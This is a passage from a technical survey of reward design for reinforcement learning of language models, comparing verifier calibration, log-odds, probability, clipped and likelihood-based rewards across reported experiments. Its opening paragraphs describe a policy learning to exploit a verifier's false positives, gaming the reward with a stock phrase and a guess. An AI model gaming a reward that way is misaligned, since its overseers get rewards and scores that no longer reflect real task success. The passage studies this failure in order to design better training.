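Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems, and the verifier's only mistake is accepting half of all wrong answers that open with a certain phrase. If the policy rarely uses the phrase, the verifier's error rate is close to zero and its Youden's index is close to 1. But an attempt that contains only the phrase and a guess earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for a real attempt without the phrase. The policy therefore learns to use the phrase, and the verifier's error rate rises. If the false acceptances also have high log-odds, an unbounded reward strengthens the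 incentive.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic errors on a relatively simple task by specifying which answers the verifier would misjudge. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning was slower, stopped early or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index predicted the outcome well. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, and that false positives a policy can learn to trigger can cause collapse even when they are rare at first.

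Systematic false positives do not always spread, however. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used an analysis plan fixed in advance and trained models from three families with checks that naturally accepted some wrong answers. The share of these wrong answers fell slightly in one family and stayed flat in the other two, and training for twice as long did not change the flat result. The checks tended to fail on the same tasks for all three families (correlations of 0.69 to 0.75), so the errors were not random. A weak check may do little harm if the policy finds no easy way to exploit it during training.

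### How training penalises confident errors

None of these scores or corrections makes the verifier less confident when it is wrong. Training the verifier differently might, depending on how heavily the loss penalises confident errors. For an incorrect response, the penalty is −log(1 − p) under logarithmic loss and p² under squared error.

| p for an incorrect response | Squared error | Logarithmic loss | Slope of squared error in D | Slope of logarithmic loss in D |
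|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.002 | 0.999 |

The squared error cannot exceed 1, so it barely increases when a verifier that is already 99% sure of a wrong verdict becomes surer. Its slope with respect to the logit also contains the factor p(1 − p) from the sigmoid, which is near zero at this confidence and makes the error hard to unlearn. The logarithmic loss keeps growing as the verifier becomes surer, and its slope approaches 1.

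Both losses are strictly proper scoring rules, so a verifier minimises its expected loss only by outputting its true probability of being right. They differ in how heavily they penalise departures from that probability. Neither rule guarantees good probabilities on new examples, and long training on the logarithmic loss can cause overconfidence, as described earlier.

### The Explanatory Verifier

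Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, used the logarithmic loss as a reward for a verifier that writes out its reasoning. Their Explanatory Verifier, based on Qwen3-8B, reads a question and two candidate answers, reasons about them and prints a rating v from 0 to 10 for each. GRPO trains it on answers with known labels. Before calculating the reward, the program converts each rating into a probability between 0.1 and 0.9:

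q = 0.1 + 0.08v

The reward for each rating is log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is not, and the program adds the two rewards. A rating of 10 gets −0.11 for a correct answer and −2.30 for an incorrect one, while a rating of 5 gets −0.69 either way. Without the conversion, a rating of 10 for an incorrect answer would get minus infinity.

The verifier gets the most reward by making q as close as possible to its real confidence. Under this conversion, the best rating is 7.5 at 70% confidence and 10 at any confidence of 90% or more. Ratings divided by ten are therefore slightly too extreme as probabilities, and the verifier gains no reward by distinguishing 90% confidence from 99.9%.

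Garg and colleagues say they chose this reward because squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. But the limits remove most of the difference between the two rewards. A verifier choosing between ratings of 5 and 10 should pick 10 if it is more than 73% sure the answer is correct, and the threshold would be 75% with squared error on ratings divided by ten. Garg and colleagues do not report a run with squared error, so it is unclear how much the logarithm contributed.

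Before training, Qwen3-8B gave nearly every answer a 10, and only about half of those answers were correct. After training, the ratings were more spread out and followed the share of correct answers much more closely. The verifier also got better at recognising pairs in which both answers were wrong. Majority voting cannot do this when the answers agree, and Qwen3-8B often repeated one wrong answer on problems it failed in all 16 attempts.

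Garg and colleagues encountered the opposite problem when they added programming tasks. Ratings clustered around 5, the safe choice for a verifier that cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Such ratings separate answers no better than ratings that are all 10. In response, the team allowed longer reasoning, removed the hardest problems and encouraged more varied output.

They also used the ratings to stop generating answers once the verifier judged one correct. With Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used. Results were mixed when a model wrote a final answer after seeing the verifier's comments. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 65% to 71% on AIME 2025, but Qwen3-32B fell from 77% to 76% on AIME 2024. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these differences are small.

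### Comparing candidates with one another

A proper loss cannot supply information that the verifier lacks. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, used the logarithmic loss to train a small verifier that judges up to 64 answers to one problem together. The verifier takes as input the internal states of the model that wrote the answers, so it can account for how the answers agree or differ.

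They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. On AIME problems, the verifier's Brier score was about half that of a simpler verifier that judged each answer alone. On AMC12, another mathematics competition, choosing the answer it scored highest out of 64 gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best competing verifier. Its confidence in the chosen answers was also better calibrated, which is a demanding test because picking the highest score favours answers that the verifier overrates.

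A version with the same design but given only one answer at a time did no better than the simpler verifier. Both versions used the same loss, so the improvement came from access to the other answers.

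## Which scores train better policies

The cleanest test would train one policy several times with the same verifier, prompts and algorithm, changing only the function that turns log-odds into rewards. Fan and colleagues came closest, and Su and colleagues ran a narrower version that compared only binary and soft rewards. Most other experiments add a graded score to an existing reward, or change both the source of the score and its scale.

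### Three rewards from one judge

Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that each came with 31 or 32 criteria. Qwen3.6-27B judged each response on every criterion. They compared three rewards, which averaged the log-odds, the probabilities or the clipped log-odds across the criteria. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt in a single pass through the prompts. They trained with each reward on three random seeds and kept all other settings the same. They evaluated the final policies on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks in English and Chinese, where a separate critic model grades responses from 10 to 100.

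| Reward | Overall | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.32 | 47.12 | 38.57 |
| Log-odds | 45.83 ± 0.39 | 48.42 ± 0.46 | 42.59 ± 0.34 |
| Probability | 48.53 ± 0.42 | 50.55 ± 0.45 | 46.00 ± 0.39 |
| Clipped log-odds | 52.24 ± 0.26 | 54.39 ± 0.24 | 49.55 ± 0.30 |

All three rewards improved the policy, but raw log-odds helped least. Probabilities did 2.7 points better, even though many of the judge's probabilities were saturated, and clipping added another 3.7 points. The standard deviations across seeds are below half a point, so these differences are unlikely to be due to luck in training.

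The ranking tests only partly predicted this result. With the same judge on RubricHub-6, clipped log-odds ranked the most groups correctly and trained the best policy. But plain log-odds ranked slightly more groups correctly than probabilities did, yet trained a worse policy. This may be because the ranking test used responses that GPT-6 Astra wrote and that Fan and colleagues selected to differ in how many criteria they met. Eight attempts by Mistral-7B at one prompt are probably closer in quality, so extreme scores would determine their order more often.

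A policy also adapts to its reward during training, which a ranking test cannot measure. Suppose a response already meets one of 32 criteria, and training raises its log-odds on that criterion from 4 to 12. This adds 0.25 to the mean log-odds reward, while turning a failed criterion at −3 into a success at 3 adds only 0.19. With probabilities, the second change adds about 50 times as much as the first. With log-odds clipped at −4 and 4, the first adds nothing. Raw log-odds may therefore have rewarded the policy for raising its scores on criteria it already met.

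Clipping may have beaten probabilities because its bounds depend on the scores in each group. Qwen3.6-27B gives some groups mostly negative scores. In one example, the sigmoid turned 18 of 24 scores into probabilities below 0.3, while clipping kept them spread out. With clipping, a policy that still fails many criteria could therefore earn some reward for partial progress.

These results cover one policy, one judge and one kind of prompt. A model did the grading, so part of the gain could reflect a style that the critic scores highly. The ranking still agrees with most of Fu and colleagues' results, in which their bounded reward usually beat raw reward-model scores.

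The experiment also left out binary rewards and verifier temperatures other than 1. Binary rewards might have done well, because 32 yes/no verdicts give 33 possible totals and eight responses would rarely all tie. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about training on a single saturated score. A very high temperature T gives GRPO nearly the same advantages as log-odds, so the result should approach the 45.8 obtained with log-odds, compared with 48.5 at T = 1. Nobody has tested whether a temperature in between, or below 1, does better than both.

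### Binary against soft rewards

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 mathematics questions and, separately, on 30,000 exam questions from many subjects. They used two verifiers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts, and three policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE, its variant REINFORCE++, and RLOO. The table gives accuracy in percent on 9,000 mathematics questions and 6,000 questions from many subjects. Before this training, the policy scored 43.4 on the mathematics questions and 15.0 on the others.

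| Algorithm | Verifier | Maths, binary | Maths, soft | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

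On mathematics, policies trained with the two rewards never scored more than 0.8 points apart. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifiers were extremely confident there, since comparing a mathematical answer with a reference is fairly easy. A saturated probability nearly equals the verdict, so the two rewards should train equally good policies.

On the other subjects, the soft reward did better in four of six comparisons and averaged 1.7 points higher across all six. It lost or tied when the training algorithm was REINFORCE++, so the advantage may depend on the algorithm. With 6,000 test questions, a difference of nearly four points is too large to come from the choice of questions. But the table doesn't report the spread across seeds, so some of that difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

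Any advantage of a soft reward probably comes from avoiding the noise of sampled verdicts. If so, it should help most on questions with ambiguous reference answers, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

Graded scores can also train worse policies than binary ones. Su and colleagues repeated the comparison with simple rules in place of a verifier. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, and the soft rule measured how many words the two shared. Switching to the soft rule lowered mathematics accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and with REINFORCE the policy ended up slightly worse than before training. The soft rule gave correct answers lower scores when they contained extra words.

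On mathematics, the choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of reward scale. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 58.8%, compared with 62.7% with the 72-billion-parameter verifier. The gap between the trained 7-billion-parameter verifier and the rule-based verifier grew with longer training. With binary rewards and RLOO, going from 20,000 to 100,000 examples raised accuracy from 63.4% to 65.0% with the trained verifier but lowered it from 58.2% to 51.7% with the rule-based one.

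### Adding a graded score to a sparse reward

Both training experiments in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* compared a baseline reward that depended on the final outcome with the same reward plus the expected grade.

The first experiment used π0, a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, on one simulated LIBERO task involving ketchup. The baseline learned only from the simulator's reward for success. In the other condition, Qwen 3.6 looked at ten frames from an attempt and graded the progress so far on the 20-level scale, three times over. The reward at step t became

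r_t = simulator reward + progress score

with the progress score between 0 and 1. Averaged over five seeds, the policy needed about 1.8 times fewer steps to reach any given success rate between 20% and 60%. It finished at 76%, compared with 69% for the baseline.

By default, the program added progress scores only to successful attempts. If the reported runs used this setting, failed attempts that came close got no credit from the verifier, although crediting them is the usual argument for graded rewards. Successful attempts that made progress early could still get higher rewards than other successes. The setting also raised the reward for every success, because each step of a successful attempt received something extra. A control that added a fixed amount to each of those steps would show how much the grades themselves contributed.

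The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy wrote 16 responses to each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their reasoning in the tournament described earlier. The program standardised the resulting scores within each group and added them, with a weight of 0.1, to rewards for a correct answer and the right format. Over three seeds, training with the added scores reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps.

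The weight of 0.1 gives the verifier more influence in some groups than in others. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, all responses have the right format, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual. In a group with eight correct and eight wrong responses, a response whose verifier score is one standard deviation above average gains about 0.2 in advantage. In a group with only wrong responses, the reward differences all come from the verifier, so the division cancels the weight and the same response gains 1. The verifier therefore has the most influence on problems that the policy never solves, where there is no correct answer to offset errors in the verifier's ranking.

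The 10% reduction in training steps also doesn't account for the verifier's computation, which may outweigh it. The first round of the tournament alone takes 16 comparisons per group, or 1,024 for each batch of 64 groups.

Both experiments suggest that a good verifier can add useful information to a sparse reward. Neither tested printed grades, verdict probabilities or log-odds as the added score, so they don't show that the expected grade was the best choice.

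### Weighting demonstrations

Chen and colleagues tested TOPReward in behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to imitate recorded demonstrations. Ordinary behaviour cloning gives every step of a demonstration equal weight. Their version uses the change in r = log P("True") from one scored prefix of the video to the next:

weight = min{ exp(β · (r_t − r_(t−1))), cap }

Here β controls how strongly the weights differ. Since r is a logarithm, the exponential equals the ratio of the two probabilities raised to the power β. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, whereas the first rise would barely change a weight based on the difference in probability. All weights are positive, so when the score falls, the robot imitates the step less but never learns to avoid it.

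Chen and colleagues report that weighting consistently raised success rates on six real tasks with a small single-armed robot. The largest gain was from 7 successes in 10 attempts with ordinary behaviour cloning to 10 in 10 with weighting. If the two policies were equally good and 17 of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three failures would come from the unweighted policy about one time in ten. Picking the best of six results makes it even more likely that the gain is partly due to chance, so the consistent improvement across tasks is better evidence than the size of the largest gain. The experiment compares weighting with no weighting, not logarithms with probabilities, and the policy never learns from its own attempts.

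### The policy's probability of a reference answer

A related group of methods uses no verifier. After the policy writes its reasoning and answer, these methods replace the answer with a reference answer and measure the probability the policy assigns to it. Reasoning that leads towards the right answer should make that probability high.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. It subtracts the average the policy gives without any reasoning, so that easy answers earn no credit, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. It also leaves out prompts whose rewards barely vary. The paper trains on 77,000 non-mathematical prompts and compares its method with rule-based rewards on seven benchmarks. The table gives average scores.

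| Policy | Before training | Rule-based reward | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 53.6 |

For Qwen, RLPR also did slightly better than General Reasoner, a method with a trained 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which scored 52.0.

The gains could come from the reward making fewer errors rather than giving finer grades. Yu and colleagues had people label responses to 50 general prompts, then measured how well each reward separated correct responses from incorrect ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rules scored 0.61 and the trained verifier 0.69, while the probability reward scored higher than both.

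On mathematics the rules reached 0.95, leaving few errors to fix, so training on mathematics problems is a closer test of whether graded scores help when the binary reward is already accurate. Yu and colleagues trained on such problems with the rule-based reward alone and then with the probability reward added. The results were mixed. The score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, rose from 44.8 to 48.8, but the score on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

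How the token probabilities are combined made a much larger difference. Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and two attempts at reasoning give them these probabilities:

| Attempt | Token probabilities | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.032 |

The mean hardly changes, but the product is five times as large for B. Yu and colleagues argue that the product overreacts to single unlikely tokens, such as a synonym that the policy would not have chosen. When they replaced the mean with what they call the sequence likelihood, TheoremQA fell from 55.4 to 33.5 and Minerva from 56.5 to 34.2, both below the untrained model. (Their formula takes the nth root of the product, but their explanation describes the product itself, so it is unclear exactly which reward failed.)

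### Short answers and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* compares binary rewards with the probability of the whole reference answer (the product of its token probabilities) and with the logarithm of that probability. The policies were 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, trained using RLOO without division by the standard deviation. Results on MATH and DeepScaleR, two mathematics datasets with short answers, are averages over two seeds.

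The policies always chose the most likely next token in the "greedy" tests and drew tokens at random according to their probabilities in the "sampled" tests. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Policy and dataset | Greedy, binary | Greedy, probability | Greedy, log | Sampled, binary | Sampled, probability | Sampled, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
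| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the three rewards performed similarly, except on Llama with DeepScaleR, where binary rewards scored 3 to 4 points lower than the others. With sampled answers, the logarithmic reward scored 7 to 13 points lower than binary rewards. The paper's explanation is that a logarithmic reward heavily penalises a policy for giving the correct answer almost no probability, so the policy learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer and samples wrong ones more often.

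The long answers were mathematical proofs and responses to general instructions, which can't be checked automatically. The table gives the average log-probability per token of the reference answers, and higher is better. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy directly on the reference answers, without reasoning.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, instructions | Qwen, instructions |
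|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.29 | −1.18 | −1.35 | −1.40 |
| Probability | −1.29 | −1.19 | −1.58 | −1.30 |
| Mean token probability | −1.12 | −1.02 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| Log-probability | −1.11 | −1.02 | −0.94 | −0.89 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.11 | −1.02 | −0.94 | −0.89 |

The probability reward stalled on proofs because the product of the token probabilities becomes too small. At an average log-probability of −1.29 per token, the probability of an answer of about 80 tokens is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so every attempt earns exactly 0. For shorter answers, the differences between rewards are nonzero but tiny, and RLOO does not enlarge them.

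The logarithm was the only reward that performed well in every setting, at least with greedy answers, but on long answers it only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the measure in the table is the quantity that both methods maximise. The policies also nearly stopped reasoning. On proofs, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability of the reference answer, so the reward favoured short reasoning from the start. Penalties for short reasoning and for drifting from the initial policy kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse. According to the paper, JEPO, a related method, eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers when trained about ten times as long, so longer training might have changed the result.

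Mean token probability is bounded and involves no logarithm, yet it nearly matched the logarithm on long answers. The failure therefore came from multiplying many token probabilities together. This explanation also fits the good results with probability rewards on short answers and, if Yu and colleagues used the plain product as their sequence-likelihood reward, the collapse they saw.

### Why the verifier question stays open

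When a verifier rejects every response in a group, taking the logarithm of its tiny probabilities restores the differences between them, as it does for long answers. The experiments on long answers show that losing these differences can stop learning.

But these rewards also depend on the policy in a way that a verifier's score does not. Let q be the policy's probability of the reference answer after it has written reasoning z. With log q as the reward, the gradient is

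E[ log q · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log q ]

The first term is the usual policy gradient for the reasoning. The second is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, and it keeps its full strength however small q is. With q itself as the reward, the gradient is

E[ q · ∇ log π(z | x) + q · ∇ log q ]

Both terms now contain the factor q, so the supervised term vanishes too. Because the reasoning became so short, much of the logarithm's success on long answers probably came from the supervised term. A separate, fixed verifier has no supervised term, so switching its score from p to log p would give only the first kind of benefit.

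The products are also far smaller than a verifier's probabilities. GRPO can easily rescale a probability of 0.00005, but no rescaling can recover a product that has rounded to 0.

Confident errors also arise differently. A verifier can come to score a wrong answer above the right one. Here the reference answer is fixed, so that can happen only if the reference is wrong. Log q also corresponds to log p rather than to log-odds, so none of these experiments tested a reward that keeps rising for responses the verifier already accepts.

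### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What differed | Repeats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Log-odds, probabilities or clipped log-odds from one judge | 3 seeds | 45.8, 48.5 and 52.2 on WritingBench |
| Su and colleagues | Binary or soft reward from one verifier | 6 pairings of algorithm and verifier | Level on mathematics; soft ahead by 1.7 points on average elsewhere |
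| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, robot task | Simulator reward with or without progress scores | 5 seeds | About 1.8 times fewer steps with scores |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, MATH | Correctness and format reward with or without verifier scores | 3 seeds | About 10% fewer steps with scores |
| Chen and colleagues | Demonstrations weighted by TOPReward or equally | 6 tasks | At best 10 of 10 successes against 7 of 10 |
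| Yu and colleagues | Rule-based reward or the RLPR method | 3 policies | RLPR ahead by 0.7 to 3.8 points |
| *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, short answers | Binary reward, probability or log-probability | 2 seeds | Mostly close with greedy answers; log-probability worst with sampled ones |
| *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, long answers | Probability, mean token probability or log-probability | 2 policies, 2 datasets | Probability failed on proofs; the other two came close to supervised fine-tuning |
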